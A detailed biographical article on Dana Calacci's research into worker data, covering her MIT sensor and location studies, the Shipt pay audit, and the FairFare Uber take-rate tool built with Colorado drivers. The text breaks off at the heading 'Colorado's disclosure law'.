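# Dana Calacci's career and research on worker data, from the MIT Media Lab to Penn State

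## Early research in Sandy Pentland's group at MIT

Dana Calacci is a computer scientist who builds tools that workers use to pool their own data and test the algorithms that set their pay. She earned her PhD at the MIT Media Lab in 2023, was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and joined Penn State as an assistant professor in 2024. She published as Dan Calacci until about 2023.

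A grocery delivery worker's phone app offers her each order at a price, times her, and may stop offering her orders if her ratings fall. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor or discipline work that a human manager would otherwise direct. Her trips also produce worker data, the records people generate by working, such as pay, tips, hours, routes and ratings. She can see only her own records, while the company can see everyone's, which gives it an advantage called an information asymmetry. If she suspects that a new formula has cut her pay, her own receipts are unlikely to settle the question, because her orders differ from week to week. But if a few hundred workers combine their receipts into one dataset (data pooling), they can compare pay for similar orders before and after the change. This would be an algorithm audit, a test of what an automated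 system does, which outsiders often conduct without access to its code.

Calacci earned her first degree, in computer science, from Northeastern University in 2015, according to Penn State's *Dana Calacci* page. She minored in political science and sociology, and published work on inferring networks of political influence from text, according to MIT Media Lab's *Dana Calacci* page. She then joined the Media Lab's Human Dynamics group under Alex "Sandy" Pentland. The group studies social behaviour using wearable sensors, phones and other large sources of data. Her work on worker audits followed this research, and in 2020 she helped workers run one at the delivery company Shipt.

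### Badges that measured conversation

Pentland's group held that the pattern of a conversation can predict a team's performance as much as the content can. *Open Badges* (Lederman, Calacci and colleagues, 2017) cites two results in support. At a European bank's call centre, Pentland's group found that how much team members contributed, and how they communicated with one another outside formal meetings, explained a third of the variation in productivity. In a laboratory study, Anita Woolley and colleagues found a general "collective intelligence" that accounted for 40% of the variance in groups' performance across tasks. Its best predictor was how equally members took turns speaking.

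The group had already built two devices to record such patterns, a shoulder-mounted sensor called the Sociometer and then the Sociometric Badge, which the firm Sociometric Solutions turned into a commercial product. Oren Lederman and Calacci built a cheap, open-source successor, Open Badges, with Angus MacMullen, Daniel Fehder, Fiona Murray and Pentland. Each badge cost about $25, fitted into a plastic name-tag holder and ran for about 40 hours on a coin battery. Its microphone detected speech, and its Bluetooth radio detected other badges nearby.

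The badges became part of Rhythm, a larger platform that also covered video calls. Lederman, Mohan and colleagues report in *Rhythm* that the badge stored only the loudness of the sound, averaged every 50 milliseconds, so nobody could reconstruct the words. Software computed the strength of each wearer's signal over a sliding one-minute window and counted the wearer as speaking when it passed a threshold. If several badges in a group passed it together, only the strongest signal counted, so that a neighbour's voice did not register as the wearer's own. From the resulting timeline, the software worked out how often each person spoke, who tended to respond to whom and how quickly one speaker followed another. Because it assumed that only one person speaks at a time, it missed interruptions in face-to-face meetings. The video version measured each caller separately and could record them.

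Participants could watch the results live on a screen, where a ball drifted towards whoever dominated the conversation and turned a deeper green as the group took more turns. The researchers also tried the badges on fifty people at a three-day workshop where six national teams drafted strategies for entrepreneurship. To see whether they could tell from the Bluetooth data who was meeting whom, they divided the average distance between teammates by the average distance between all participants. The ratio was 0.83 during one half-hour of lectures and 0.29 during one half-hour of team meetings. Afterwards they drew up a report for each team on who had done the talking. In one team, the government representatives had become more dominant by the third day.

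So the instrument could distinguish a lecture from a team meeting. Lederman and colleagues relied on earlier studies of a similar display for evidence on whether the instrument's feedback made teams work better. According to *Rhythm Badge* (Lederman, 2018), research groups in the US, Latin America, Europe and Asia were testing and using the badges by the end of 2018, with support from the Kauffman Foundation.

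Looking beyond research, Lederman and colleagues imagined organisations in which software would recommend, in real time, whom an employee should talk to in order to improve the flow of information. They gave one sentence to concerns about the data, noting that they were "intensely personal" and that future designs would have to consider who owned them. Calacci's biography at the end of the paper describes her interest as systems for "measuring and engineering complex human networks".

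She also co-founded Riff Learning, a company that drew partly on her master's work at the lab. A 2020 conference biography lists her as co-founder and scientific adviser of Riff Analytics, presumably the same company, and describes its products as AI tools that help people learn to collaborate.

### Income segregation from phone locations

Calacci's next large dataset came from phones, which cover whole cities, whereas badges could cover a workshop. Researchers usually measure income segregation by where people live, although most people spend much of the day somewhere else. *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities* (2021) measured it by where people go. Esteban Moro led the work, with Calacci, Xiaowen Dong and Pentland.

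The location-data company Cuebiq supplied records from October 2016 to March 2017 for 4.5 million phones in 11 metropolitan areas. The researchers matched stops of more than five minutes to a list of 1.1 million venues from Foursquare. They treated the place where a phone usually spent the night as its owner's home, and used the median household income of that census block group, a small neighbourhood unit, as a stand-in for the owner's income. They then sorted the people in each city into four income groups of equal size.

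A venue is perfectly mixed if each group accounts for a quarter of the time that people spend there. The measure adds up the departures from a quarter and scales the total to run from 0 to 1:

S = 2/3 × (|a − 1/4| + |b − 1/4| + |c − 1/4| + |d − 1/4|)

Here a, b, c and d are the four groups' shares of the time. An even split gives an S of 0. If one group accounts for all the time, the differences from 25% add up to 1.5 and S is 1. A café with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% scores about 0.27. To score a person, the researchers averaged the shares at all the places the person visited, weighted by the time spent at each, and applied the same formula.

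Where people lived was a poor guide to whom they encountered. Only 3% of encounters, meaning calculated chances of exposure at the same venue rather than observed meetings, were between residents of the same block group, while 78% were between people from different census districts of roughly 150,000 residents. A well-mixed venue could be across the street from a highly segregated one. Museums and airports tended to be more mixed than grocery stores and places of worship.

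Two habits largely explained people's segregation scores: how often they tried new places, and how often those places were ones where their own income group was in the minority. A simulation that gave each person only these two numbers produced scores that correlated at 0.78 with the real ones. In a separate regression, the places people went and the distances they travelled accounted for 55% of the explanatory power, and the characteristics of their home neighbourhoods accounted for 45%.

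Money, transport and working hours also affect where people go, so the study cannot show that the 55% is the part of segregation that people choose. Moro and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and not causal. The method excluded people without a stable home and people on night shifts. It also could not distinguish a conversation from a transaction, so a cashier from a poor district who serves rich customers all day may be scored as well integrated.

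### The risks of location data

Two years before that study appeared, Calacci had co-written a paper on the dangers of the kind of data behind it, *The tradeoff between the utility and risk of location data* (2019), with Alex Berke, Kent Larson and Pentland. The paper starts from the weakness of anonymisation. It cites a 2013 study of phone records from 1.5 million people, in which four known times and places were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helps only slowly. Uniqueness falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser retains about 80% of the uniqueness.

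Calacci and colleagues then considered what firms and the public could do with an imaginary location dataset at four levels of detail. The most detailed version records exact locations under a personal identifier. Advertisers had already used data like this to target emergency-room patients with ads for injury lawyers. The least detailed version records only the neighbourhood a visitor came from, the neighbourhood visited and the time, which is still enough to map populations in countries without a census. Some privacy risk remains even in this version, because other researchers had reconstructed individual paths from similar data with 73% accuracy.

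Calacci and colleagues deliberately left the paper's curve of usefulness against risk as a sketch, because they objected to treating either quantity as a property of the dataset alone. A citizen and an undocumented immigrant can appear in the same file and face very different dangers from it. For usefulness, they asked "utility for whom?" Their examples suggest that commercial uses mostly depend on picking out individuals, while most public uses, such as transport planning, need only totals (policing and immigration enforcement are the large exception). If that is right, aggregating the data would make them much less useful to firms but only slightly less useful to the public, and firms have no reason to do it voluntarily. Calacci and colleagues pointed out that the data come from the public and mainly enrich private companies. They asked whether the law could compel the companies to share,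 as Seattle had tried with Lyft's trip records, and left the question open.

In 2020, as governments began to consider tracking phones to fight COVID-19, Calacci argued against it in a Gizmodo op-ed, partly on technical grounds. Phone GPS is accurate to about 16 feet in good conditions and worse near buildings, but official guidance at the time concerned contact within six feet. Phones also report their positions at irregular intervals, so the data often cannot show whether two people were in a place at the same time. She expected many false alarms, especially in the dense cities whose hospitals were already full. She preferred Bluetooth, which can distinguish people six feet apart from people on different floors, with the records encrypted on the user's phone.

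She also argued, on political grounds, that emergency surveillance tends to outlast the emergency and that fines for breaking quarantine would fall hardest on service workers who could not afford to stay at home. She allowed that aggregated location data might help direct policy, but warned that using them lends legitimacy to the "massive, invasive datasets" that advertisers had gathered. The warning also applies to her own segregation study, which used records from Cuebiq, a location-data company, although Cuebiq's users had opted in and the researchers worked under a strict contract.

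### Amazon Ring's Neighbors network

Calacci studied Amazon Ring's surveillance network using data the company had not offered her. Ring sells doorbell cameras, and its companion app, Neighbors, lets people post videos and warnings for others who live nearby. In 2019 she worked out how the app communicated with Amazon's servers and used the same channel to collect every US post since the beginning of 2017, as she told a hacker conference in *One Ring to Surveil Them All* (Calacci, 2020). By the time of the talk, Ring had partnerships with more than 900 police departments, and she argued that no legal protections ensured responsible control of the network. She shared an early map with the journalists Cameron and Mehrotra and told them that she wanted to understand what makes a community "more likely to engage in self-surveillance" (*Ring's hidden data let us map Amazon's sprawling home surveillance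 network*). A drawback of her method was that it copied videos of passers-by who had not agreed to the filming or the research.

Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022) reported the full study in *The Cop In Your Neighbor's Doorbell*. They used spatial regression, a statistical technique that allows for the resemblance between neighbouring areas, to estimate which characteristics of a county predict use of the app. They examined Los Angeles, one of the most active areas, more closely with a topic model, which sorts large numbers of posts into themes by the words that tend to occur together. They also ran a survey experiment there, in which they varied what respondents saw and compared their answers.

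The Los Angeles work showed that users actively present the people in their videos as criminal or suspicious, and that a neighbourhood's racial make-up significantly affects how much its residents post. *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* more tentatively reports "some evidence" that residents may use the app for racial gatekeeping, particularly in white neighbourhoods that border non-white ones. That caution seems right, because posts include only the fraction of footage that camera owners choose to publish, and the neighbourhood findings come from a single city.

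### From measuring people to controlling the data

These projects suggest that Calacci moved from measuring people to asking who controls the measurements. This is an inference, and the publication dates don't fully fit it, because the warning about location data came out before the segregation study. Her descriptions of herself also changed. As a student, she said she wanted to engineer human networks, but by the 2020 conference she described herself as studying how data governance could help "communities and worker collectives".

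In her 2023 dissertation, *Centering Communities in Research and Technology Design*, Calacci links the segregation and Ring studies to the Shipt audit through a single problem. She writes that large companies know more and more about how communities behave, while the communities lack the tools to use their own data. She calls this an "information asymmetry". She presents the segregation study as an example of large-scale analysis that can put a community's agency first. That reading is generous, since a company supplied the records and the people carrying the phones had no part in the study's design.

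Calacci helped build WeClock, an open-source app, mainly with the Guardian Project, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. Like the Media Lab's tools, WeClock relies on sensors, here the ones in a worker's phone, and it logs location, steps and hours. But workers collect the records themselves and can share them with organisers, for instance as evidence of unpaid wages. Calacci, who had worked as a bicycle courier for a few months, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that owning such data was not the end goal. She said that worker data builds power only in the aggregate, and only when the analysis starts from questions that the workers themselves are asking.

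## The Shipt pay audit and the doctoral dissertation, 2020 to 2023

Shipt, a grocery delivery company that Target bought in 2017, had always published its pay formula. It paid its workers, whom it calls shoppers, $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before any tip. Early in 2020, Shipt began moving some shoppers to a formula it did not disclose. Workers called the new formula V2 and wanted to know whether it had cut their pay.

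Shipt said that V2 based pay on the effort an order took rather than its value. That is a reasonable aim, since under the old formula a $200 order paid $20 whether the shopper had to find three expensive items or a hundred cheap ones. Marketplace's *Shipt gig workers boycott new pay algorithm* (2020) listed busy stores and bad traffic among the factors in V2. But Shipt did not say how much each factor counted, so shoppers could no longer check their pay with simple arithmetic.

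In Vice's *Target's Delivery App Workers to Be Paid by a Blackbox Algorithm Nationwide*, workers in some of the first cities to get V2 said their hourly earnings had dropped 15 to 50%. One shopper had earned $16.32 on an 89-item order that would previously have paid $27.50. A Shipt spokesperson replied that pay had "remained stable overall".

Calacci later told the story in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Slashdot's 2024 digest of her article, *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*, describes shoppers comparing notes on Facebook and Reddit. Shipt censored posts and banned critics in its official Facebook group, according to Vice. Willy Solis, a shopper in Dallas and an organiser with the nonprofit Gig Workers Collective, helped start a private group called the SHIpT List. It had nearly 3,000 members by November, according to Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest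 entrants in the growing gig workers rights* (2020).

### From screenshots to a texting bot

The Shipt app showed shoppers their past orders but could not export them. So shoppers sent screenshots, often dozens at a time, to organisers who typed each order into a spreadsheet. Because the old pay formula was public, the organisers could mark any order whose pay did not match it as a V2 order. They were already making this comparison before they met Calacci, and it became the basis of the audit. But the typing took many hours, and they could not also tell each shopper what the records showed.

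Coworker.org, a nonprofit that supports workers' campaigns, was involved in the collection and partnered with Calacci, then a PhD student, in the summer of 2020. She built a prototype that read the screenshots automatically. Given a choice between a website and a phone number that shoppers could text, the organisers strongly preferred texting. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) explains that many platform workers do not own a desktop computer. The organisers also hoped to maintain the tool over time, and a texting bot would need less upkeep than a website.

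The Shipt Calculator, as they called it, worked in four steps:

1. A shopper texted the number, gave the metropolitan area where they worked and sent screenshots of their order history. Coworker.org's instructions, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0* (2020), asked for no more than three at a time.
2. Text-recognition software picked out each order's value, pay, tip and delivery date.
3. The program stored each order as a record in a database and texted the shopper to confirm.
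4. After ten orders, the shopper could text PAY or TIPS for a summary. A third command, METRO, gave average pay in the shopper's area once at least ten other shoppers there had registered.

In one sample reply to PAY, V2 had priced 13 of the shopper's 26 orders, and the average order had paid $16.99, when the old formula would have paid $17.87. Shoppers could also download or delete their records.

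The researchers used co-design, making the questions and tools jointly with the people who would use them. Organisers spoke to shoppers one on one and took their concerns to video meetings with the researchers. Together they settled on five questions: how Shipt had rolled out V2, whether it paid differently, how many workers it affected, whether it affected some more than others, and what shoppers earned per hour. The organisers also edited the bot's messages in a shared document. When shoppers complained that the bot had misread their pay or sent them files they could not follow, the researchers fixed the problem.

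However, they ran no formal user tests and kept no log of which summaries shoppers asked for. Since 47% of contributors sent all their orders on a single day, it is unclear whether shoppers found the replies useful enough to return.

### What the audit found

The audit compared what Shipt paid for each order with what the old formula would have paid for the same order. One order in the paper was for $187.55 of goods:

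Old pay = $5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07

Shipt paid $14.00 for one order, $5.07 less than the old rate, so Calacci and Pentland labelled the order V2 and counted the difference as a loss. Another order, for $170.03, paid exactly the old rate of $17.75, so they labelled it V1.

Comparing average pay per order, $13.58 under V2 and $12.36 under V1, would have been misleading because the V2 orders might just have been larger. Comparing each order's pay under the two formulas removes this problem, but it cannot show whether shoppers would have accepted different orders if the old formula had stayed.

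By October 2020 the Calculator had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Calacci and Pentland removed records that looked misread and workers with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Shipt had used V2 to set the pay for 3,119 of these orders. Calacci and Pentland could find no pattern in the rollout. Some shoppers had been on V2 since February, others were still on the old formula in mid-October, and some received a mixture of the two.

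On average, V2 paid workers $0.57 more per order than the old formula would have. (Calacci and Pentland call this an 8% rise, although $0.57 is about 4% of average pay per order under V2.) But 41% of workers earned less under V2, and half of those lost at least 10%.

Both results can be true because large gains for some workers can outweigh smaller losses for others. Suppose that 41 of every 100 workers lose $1.50 an order, 32 gain $3.70 and the rest see no change. Average pay then rises by 57 cents an order. The dollar amounts are invented, but the proportions are close to those in the paper, where almost a third of workers gained. Drew Ambrogi, a campaigner at Coworker.org, objected to describing such a change by its average. In Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, he said that cutting the pay of 40% of people is "not a pay raise".

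The same people tended to lose week after week. In a report on the early results, which Coworker.org quoted in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), Calacci points out that random errors in estimating effort would have spread the losses evenly across workers. That is a good argument against chance, but the pattern also fits Shipt's explanation. A shopper whose customers live near the store and buy a few expensive things would lose every week under a formula that rewarded driving and item counts, as Shipt said V2 did. The Calculator collected neither distances nor item counts. Calacci and Pentland write that something about V2 "punished certain shoppers", but acknowledge that their design limits what they can infer. They checked for a pattern by state and found none.

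Hourly pay was harder to estimate, because the screenshots gave delivery times but not working hours. Calacci and Pentland treated the time between a worker's first and last deliveries of the day as a shift. These shifts averaged 8.2 hours, and an order took about 1.1 hours. Before tips, 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage, but only 29% of workers had any such shift. In Ohio, where the minimum was $8.70, median hourly pay under V2 was $7.57.

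These figures are rough. They count breaks and work for other apps as hours, which makes pay look lower than it was, but they leave out expenses such as fuel and the time spent on the first order before its delivery, which makes it look higher. Tips averaged more than $10 an order, so many shoppers took home well over the minimum wage, but 26% of orders brought no tip. Shipt treated its shoppers as independent contractors, who are not guaranteed a minimum wage.

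### Shipt's response and the limits of the data

Shipt's spokesperson told Modern Retail that the study seemed to come from "a very small number of self-identified individuals". This is a fair description, since the final sample was less than one in a thousand of Shipt's roughly 200,000 shoppers. Organisers recruited through social media and workers' forums, where people who suspected a pay cut were probably more likely to take part. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 41% therefore cannot be generalised to Shipt's whole workforce, although Coworker.org did so in its report, writing that V2 appeared to have reduced the pay of "2 in 5 workers".

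The objection does not affect the result for the contributors. About 57 of them were earning less than the old formula would have paid, while Shipt was saying that pay was stable overall. Shipt could have used its own records to determine how many others were in the same position.

The company also told Gizmodo that it was already transparent, because each offer showed a pay range with a guaranteed minimum and shoppers could decline the offer. But the pay range for one order does not show a shopper whether the formula has become less generous. The shopper with the 89-item order also told Vice that declining offers had hurt his acceptance rating, which affected how many offers he received.

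The software that read the screenshots sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6, which would look like a severe V2 pay cut. Calacci and Pentland therefore kept only orders where the pay and the tip added up to the recorded total. That should catch most misread payments, but not misread order values. If the software read a $150 order as $50, an ordinary V1 payment would look like a V2 raise, so the remaining errors could push the results in either direction. They also excluded orders above $500, which may have removed some of the biggest cuts, since shoppers complained particularly about their pay on large orders.

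The first press reports made the sample look larger than it probably was. Coworker.org and Gizmodo reported the 41% figure with a database of 213 shoppers and 6,503 data points. In *Bargaining with the algorithm*, Calacci gives the same percentage for 94 workers and 3,475 orders. She and Pentland found 41% again with 140 workers, which is reassuring, though the average gain fell from $0.99 to $0.57 an order. The early report also said that the share of shoppers losing money had reached 60% in the latest week. The 2022 paper does not repeat this, and a single week just after the nationwide rollout is weak evidence of a trend.

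Coworker.org published the findings on October 15, 2020, two days before shoppers began a planned three-day stoppage whose main demand was the return of the old formula. In late November Shipt was still defending V2, and Solis told Modern Retail that "we're getting somewhere, it's just taking a long time". In her IEEE Spectrum article, Calacci credits the workers with creating transparency "despite a corporation's wishes". They had shown how V2 affected their pay, but the formula remained secret.

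### Digital workerism

Calacci and Pentland present the Calculator as a step towards "digital workerism", by which they mean research that starts from workers' own questions and leaves workers able to repeat it. They credit the idea to other scholars, including Englert, Woodcock and Cant, whose *Digital Workerism* (2020) applied the methods of Italian workerism, or *operaismo*, to digital workplaces.

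The Italian workerists of the 1960s responded to rapid changes in industry by studying work through the experience of the people doing it. They disagreed about whether the purpose was to gain sociological knowledge or to build political coalitions. Calacci and Pentland borrow the workerists' distinction between a "hot inquiry", which investigates an immediate dispute, and co-research, a longer practice through which workers get used to investigating their own conditions. The pay change at Shipt called for a hot inquiry, but the Calculator was meant to remain in use after that inquiry ended.

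American unions set another precedent. Early in the 20th century, followers of the engineer Frederick Taylor timed workers' movements to set wages "objectively". Unions later responded by demanding employers' data and running their own time studies, though they struggled to find technically trained staff. Calacci and Pentland argue that app workers face the same shortage of skills, and that the data are now harder to get because platforms treat their pay formulas as intellectual property.

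The audit only partly met its own standard. The questions came from shoppers, but when the paper appeared, no worker group had used the Calculator without researchers, and analysing the results still required someone who could program. Calacci and Pentland call this "a major weakness of this work". They add that the workers did not own the pooled data, which the researchers held under a conventional arrangement.

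They also cite the sociologist Karen Gregory's concern about the balance of power between workers and the academics who study them. The paper has two authors, both from MIT, who thank the organisers in the acknowledgements. At a 2022 conference on algorithmic fairness, however, Calacci shared a keynote on the audit with Solis, Ambrogi and Vanessa Bain, the head organiser of the Gig Workers Collective.

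### WeClock and GigBox

Calacci worked on two other tools that could be used beyond a single dispute. WeClock, the app that logs hours and movement through a phone's sensors, was mainly for conventional workplaces. Christina Colclough led the team behind it, according to Bectu's *Clocking big tech*. Calacci told the Internet Health Report that several US unions had piloted it, and that it had a smartwatch version for people who could not take a phone to work, such as some warehouse staff.

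GigBox recorded mileage, expenses, waiting time and pay for delivery workers who switch between apps, so that they could compare what each app really paid per hour. Workers could also share their records with organisers and researchers. The code was open, but the licence barred companies from selling it as a product. In *Gigbox*, Calacci says she had to put development on hold for other PhD work, and she directs workers who want to track their pay to Driver's Seat, a data cooperative. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a Princeton-based group that helps workers audit the systems that manage them, later took GigBox up with funding from Mozilla, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Giving gig workers the transparency they deserve*.

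### The 2023 dissertation

The Shipt audit became the third study in Calacci's dissertation, after studies of income segregation and Amazon Ring. MIT Media Lab's *Dan Calacci Dissertation Defense* lists Pentland as the supervisor and Colclough and Andrés Monroy-Hernández of Princeton as committee members. Calacci asks what methods, tools and policies could help communities use their own data and break up companies' concentrated power over it. She argues that computational research can do this if researchers organise it around a community's needs, and she presents each study as a different way of producing knowledge, with its own ethics.

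Of the three studies, only the Shipt audit let the people concerned help choose the questions and collect the evidence. It therefore supports her argument much more strongly than the other two, even though its dataset is by far the smallest.

The dissertation also discusses the "legal and logistical obstacles" to such research and proposes ways around them. The Shipt paper gives examples of these obstacles. Workers can sometimes obtain their records through a data subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. But companies often respond poorly, and the data they provide reflects what management chose to record. In a 2021 European case, Uber said drivers might not get their full GPS histories because of passengers' privacy, although drivers could have logged the same routes on their own phones.

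Workers can collect data without the company's help, but this requires secure software, research design and statistical skill, which few worker groups have. Surveys are easier but too coarse to measure a change in a pay formula. Calacci and Pentland argue that workers would have to use their data rights collectively, because one person's records reveal so little.

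## Princeton, the FairFare tool and the case for collective data rights

After her PhD, Calacci became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The Shipt audit had shown how much effort workers needed to gather evidence about their pay. At Princeton she helped build FairFare, a tool that gathered such evidence automatically, and argued that the law should give workers a collective say over workplace data.

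FairFare came out of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which launched in 2022, according to its website. The Mozilla Foundation says the Observatory grew out of work by Calacci and Danny Spitzberg on tools for gig workers to investigate their conditions. Samantha Dalal, then a PhD student at the University of Colorado Boulder, joined them. The foundation's *Auditing AI* (2023) lists the Observatory among eight projects that received up to $50,000 each. The grant was for GigBox, an app for comparing pay across platforms, but it also paid for part of FairFare.

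Andrés Monroy-Hernández, a Princeton computer scientist who had sat on Calacci's dissertation committee, was FairFare's principal investigator. Calacci, Dalal and Varun Nagaraj Rao, a Princeton PhD student, share equal credit for the main paper. According to Penn State, where Calacci now works, she still helps direct the Observatory.

### The case for collective data rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to make a data subject access request. A driver who makes one should receive a copy of her own records, but nobody else's.

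*From access to understanding* (Calacci and Stein, 2023) argues that data protection law has the wrong aim because it treats each worker as an individual "data subject" with a right to privacy. Companies now use data to decide the basic conditions of a job, especially in the gig economy, so rules about workplace data are in effect rules about working conditions. In a seminar at Princeton CITP, Calacci argued that the law's focus on the individual ignores why workers want the data, which is to gain more collective control over their work.

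Calacci and Stein therefore favour co-determination, in which workers share in management's decisions. Germany and Austria already do this through works councils, which represent a company's employees. Dencik, Brand and Murphy point out in *What do data rights do for workers?* (2024) that these councils have a right to take part in decisions about workplace technology and can veto some of them. They also quote Calacci and Stein's view that regulation "should primarily focus on creating circumstances that increase worker power".

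Access requests have also worked badly in practice. Uber gave drivers data from their phones' motion sensors in 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021, and the drivers could not tell whether it had stopped collecting the data or was withholding it. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, gives this example in *Data Laws at Work* (2025), which presents the most serious challenge to relying on data rights. She studied drivers who went to court for their data, won, and gained little from it.

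James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange after Uber used his own records against him in a lawsuit over whether he was self-employed. The company showed that in one week he had worked 91 hours and refused 60% of the rides it sent him. The nonprofit and a drivers' union represented eleven drivers who wanted to know how Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, set pay, assigned work and dismissed people. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. Ola listed the kinds of data it used to assign rides, such as a driver's cancellations and "fraud probability score", but did not say how much each one counted. By January 2025 Uber had still not provided adequate information and had paid a large penalty instead.

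Dubal doubts that fuller answers would have helped much. A company can change its formula once drivers understand it. These systems also tend to rate workers relative to one another, so a driver who knows the formula still can't predict what she will earn. Dubal would ban the harmful practices outright, as minimum-wage law bans low pay, and would forbid companies to use automated systems to set wages or dismiss people.

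Farrar partly agrees. He told Dubal that drivers work out the logic "and then the rule changes". But he defends data rights as "part of a movement building model", in which workers learn how a company controls them and unions campaign on what they learn. His group's requests have also helped some dismissed drivers get their jobs back.

Dubal's evidence seems to count against access rights more than against co-determination. The drivers had won a right to an explanation, but they could not stop Uber or Ola from changing the system. A works council with a veto might have been able to. Calacci and Stein face a harder problem, because co-determination requires an organised workforce and about 77% of workers in the EU do not belong to a union. A ban would cover even workers who have nobody to negotiate for them. Dencik and colleagues, who interviewed officials from 15 British unions, add that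 data rights can distract from building workers' power where unions are weak. One official worried that a union that joined decisions about a surveillance system was "sort of sanctioning its use".

Workers have seldom used access requests collectively. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes an exception, in which moderators in African countries with weak or no data protection law used the GDPR to demand records from their employers. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, warns that the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus appears to let companies charge for access requests or refuse them.

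### Designing FairFare with Colorado drivers

Most American drivers could not have brought cases like those in Amsterdam. According to Dubal, 18 US states have privacy laws modelled on the GDPR, but only California's covers workers. FairFare requires no legal request because drivers log in to their own accounts and share the data there.

Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed the FairFare tool with a union, Colorado Independent Drivers United. The union had failed to get a bill on ride-hailing transparency through the state legislature in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had found the companies' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union wanted its own data for the 2024 session.

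Members first talked about bonuses, which they suspected Uber of designing so that drivers would narrowly miss the target. But offers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, so drivers would have had to take screenshots while driving. In late July an organiser suggested the take rate, which is the share of a passenger's fare, excluding tips, that the platform keeps. Several drivers had met passengers who were angry about the price, and the drivers had shown them how little of it they received.

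To calculate a take rate, the researchers needed the passenger's price and the driver's pay for the same ride. They proposed putting a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan the code and enter what they had paid, drivers would enter their pay for the trip, and the researchers would match the two entries by the car's code and the time.

Drivers immediately saw that Uber might close a driver's account if a passenger complained about the request, and that the flyer might also break Uber's advertising rules. The researchers write that their design had seemed sensible to them until the drivers explained the danger.

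A member of the team then found that Argyle, a payroll data service that covers gig work, could retrieve passengers' prices from Uber drivers' accounts. To test this, a researcher who drove part-time for Uber gave another researcher several rides, and Argyle's records matched what both of them saw in the app. Argyle's Lyft data did not include passengers' prices, so the study covered only Uber.

A driver signs up on a website, agrees to share data and logs in to Uber through Argyle, which copies the whole trip history and updates it daily. FairFare then texts the driver a short survey, followed by their average, highest and lowest take rates. This is much less work than sending screenshots to the Shipt Calculator, FairFare's predecessor. But drivers have to trust another company with their data, and Uber could use a subpoena to find out who took part. Organisers still depended on the researchers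 to analyse the data and send them the results as slides.

### How much Uber kept

The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list and WhatsApp groups and in person at the airport. They contributed 76,625 rides from January 2017 to November 2024. The researchers used this formula:

Take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider price − tips) × 100

If a passenger pays $23, including a $3 tip, and Uber charges a $6 fee, the take rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. The average take rate in the study was also 30%.

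The paper's other averages don't quite fit the 30% figure. The average passenger paid $24.71, including a $2.82 tip, and Uber's average fee was $7.44, or 34% of the price without the tip. The 30% may be an average of each ride's percentage, which would give cheap rides as much weight as expensive ones. But dividing the fee by the price including the tip also gives 30%, so the figure could be a mistake.

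Calacci and colleagues also dropped rides with a negative take rate, on which Uber lost money, for instance because it had given the passenger a discount. Dropping these rides raises the average take rate. If Uber keeps 40% of one fare and 30% of another but loses 10% on a third, the average is 20% with the third ride and 35% without it. The paper does not give the number of rides dropped, so the effect could be trivial or large.

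The take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024 before starting to rise again. The researchers believe that in early 2022 Uber brought "upfront pricing" to many US cities, replacing fixed rates per mile and minute with pay that an algorithm sets for each trip. They could not date the switch in Colorado, so they could not test its effect. Because the sample had only 45 drivers, some of the change could also come from who was driving in which year. However, the take rate for 440 drivers outside Colorado, which averaged 28%, rose and fell in a similar way.

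Before seeing their results, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares. The researchers put the actual figure at 33%, and the drivers thought 21% would be fair. Drivers may have guessed too high because they mostly heard about prices from passengers who were angry enough to mention them. Uber's share of individual fares varied widely, from about 10% to 80%, according to Schwarz (2025) in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*. Dalal told Schwarz that this variation, which an average does not show, makes it hard for drivers to plan their work.

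### Why other estimates are higher

Early campaign material gave much higher figures. In More Perfect Union's *How Uber Robs Its Drivers*, Dalal said that preliminary data showed a take rate of about 53% on rides with surge pricing, when Uber raises fares because demand is high, and 46% on other rides. These were the most common rates, not averages. In the final Colorado data, the most common rate was 39% on surge rides and 27% on others, but the average was 31% on surge rides and 30% overall.

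That explains only part of the gap, because the most common rates also fell by 14 to 19 percentage points between the campaign and the paper. The preliminary data may have included more rides from the years when take rates were highest, or more from outside Colorado, because a second drivers' group was also collecting data. Neither More Perfect Union nor the paper explains the difference.

The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, estimated in July 2025 that Uber and Lyft both took about 40% on average. It put Uber's rate at 42%, up from 32% before upfront pricing. NELP drew on surveys, drivers' reports and company accounts, and its figures are more recent than most of FairFare's rides. The definition may matter too, because FairFare counts only what Argyle labels as platform fees. If everything except the driver's base pay and tip counted as Uber's share, FairFare's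 averages would give 38%, close to NELP's estimate.

The findings on the direction of change are harder to reconcile. NELP reports that Uber's take rose after upfront pricing, while FairFare's data show it falling for about two years after upfront pricing was probably introduced. A sample of 45 drivers from one union can't settle which trend holds nationally, and Uber does not publish the figures that could.

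### Colorado's disclosure law

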